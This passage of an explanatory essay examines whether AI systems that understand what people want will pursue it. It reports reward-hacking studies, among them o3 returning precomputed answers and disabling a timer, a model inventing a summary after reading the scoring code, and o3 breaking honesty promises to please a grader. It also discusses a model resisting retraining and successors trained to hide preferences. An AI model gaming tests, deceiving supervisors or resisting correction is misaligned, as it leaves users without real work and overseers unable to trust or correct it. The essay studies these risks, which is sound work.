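Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict human judgements. He had stressed how complicated wishes are because all of that complexity has to get into the AI's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into the AI's predictions. He also thought the most important things for an AI to value, such as having a low impact on the world, weren't ordinary human values and so weren't in the training data.

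A reader summed up Barnett's side by saying that the target now has a very short description, "call GPT and ask it what's good". Another objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short and has never solved the problem. Others said this comparison was unfair because a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the system making the decision and have access to all of that system's information.

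A year later, Barnett restated his case with less weight on what models understand and more on what they do. He wrote that they usually do what the user meant, so the old picture of an AI that rigidly pursues a badly specified goal fits them poorly. That seems right. Sensible action is some evidence about a model's goals, not just the understanding that a sensible answer to a moral question shows. The evidence is limited, though, because a model that aims to help and one that aims for a high rating will act the same way whenever helping earns a high rating.

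### When models know better

AI systems sometimes act against what a user wants even when they can correctly identify it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 cheated on programming tests. In one task, it had to write very fast code. Its program instead found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and disabled the timer. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

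This behaviour was rare in one large set of tasks, occurring in 0.7% of runs, but on one particular task o3 eventually cheated in every run. On another task, telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. It also cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the instructions presented the work as helping scientists, though METR thinks the setting may have looked contrived to the model. Some cheating may also come from a belief that a test is a game in which unusual solutions are welcome.

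*BAITBENCH* (2026) gave newer models machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts. The models didn't take the shortcuts in 42.9% of runs. When they did, six of the seven models showed they knew it in at least 88% of cases, according to another AI model that read the records. They didn't always show disapproval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned the shortcut's validity in 34.7% of its cheating runs, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in only 1.1% and more often described the shortcut as a success. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) has clearer cases, in which models state the rules of a game in their reasoning and then break them.

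Training seems to be part of the cause. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models in eight settings where they could score well by doing something their users wouldn't want. In one, a model had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring code, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary. The researchers also compared four models with versions that had been trained further to reason, which rewards correct answers. The reasoning versions exploited the scoring 32% to 170% more often. They were also more capable, so some of the increase may come from finding loopholes that the earlier versions missed.

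*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whose wishes a model follows. The researchers took versions of o3 from early and late in a training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. One copy learned from invented documents that the grader (the automated process that scores a model's work) rewarded finishing tasks, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor.

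| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had learned what its developers wanted and what the grader rewarded, and it mostly did what the grader rewarded. This shows that a model can become more responsive to what earns a reward as training goes on, even when it can identify that its developers want something else. The result doesn't show how the released o3 would behave, because safety training might have changed this.

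These studies support, on a small scale, Bensinger's distinction between knowing and caring. The models understood their instructions, so the results don't support the idea of AI as a literal-minded genie. They also don't refute Barnett's claim about usual behaviour, because most of the tests were designed to give the models a chance to cheat.

### Which comes first, the goals or the understanding?

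Part of Bensinger's argument is that a system may acquire its goals before it understands what its developer wants. For example, a developer might reward an early system whenever customers seem pleased, before the system can tell a customer it has helped from one it has flattered. The system may end up with the goal of pleasing people. Years later it understands the difference perfectly, but its goal is still to please people, and it may resist retraining because that would make it worse at pleasing them.

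Language models have partly reversed this order, because they learn about people from text before most of the training that shapes their behaviour. In the discussion of Barnett's essay, one of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that neither Yudkowsky nor the colleague had expected AI to handle language so well before it could match people at science.

If a system understands what people want before it is trained to pursue it, training the right goal should be easier, because the training only has to point to a concept the system already has. Picking one concept out of a million takes about 20 yes-or-no choices (2²⁰ is roughly a million), while describing human values from scratch might take millions. But "what the user wants" may be no easier to point to than "what the grader will reward". If the two agree throughout training, the rewards don't favor either one. Højmark and colleagues note that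 simply adding more varied training tasks may not fix this, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on those too.

Self-improvement could make the mismatch worse. METR points out that AI research has clearer measures of success than safety research, so a system that cheats whenever the measure is weak might still speed up AI research while holding back safety research. Small errors could also accumulate. If each generation of AI had a 99% chance of passing on the developers' intentions intact, those intentions would have about an 82% chance of surviving twenty generations.

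There are also reasons to expect self-improvement to help. Bensinger had in mind a single program that grows out of a "seed" and keeps its original goals. Today's developers usually train a successor instead, so they can correct a bad goal in one generation when they train the next. AI systems that understood people better would also be better graders, because they could notice when a customer is merely being flattered. AI agents have already reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including sycophancy. Developers also may not have to get a system's motivations exactly right. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that they should aim for systems that follow instructions safely, which leaves more room for error than giving a system the right long-term goals. On this view, it matters most that the system refuses to go rogue.

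These advantages depend on who controls the training. As long as people decide what to reward, they can use a system's better understanding to correct its successors. Once AI systems design the training themselves, a successor's goals depend on what those systems care about as well as what they understand. A system that knew exactly what people wanted, but preferred high scores, might train a successor that shared its preference and was better at hiding it.
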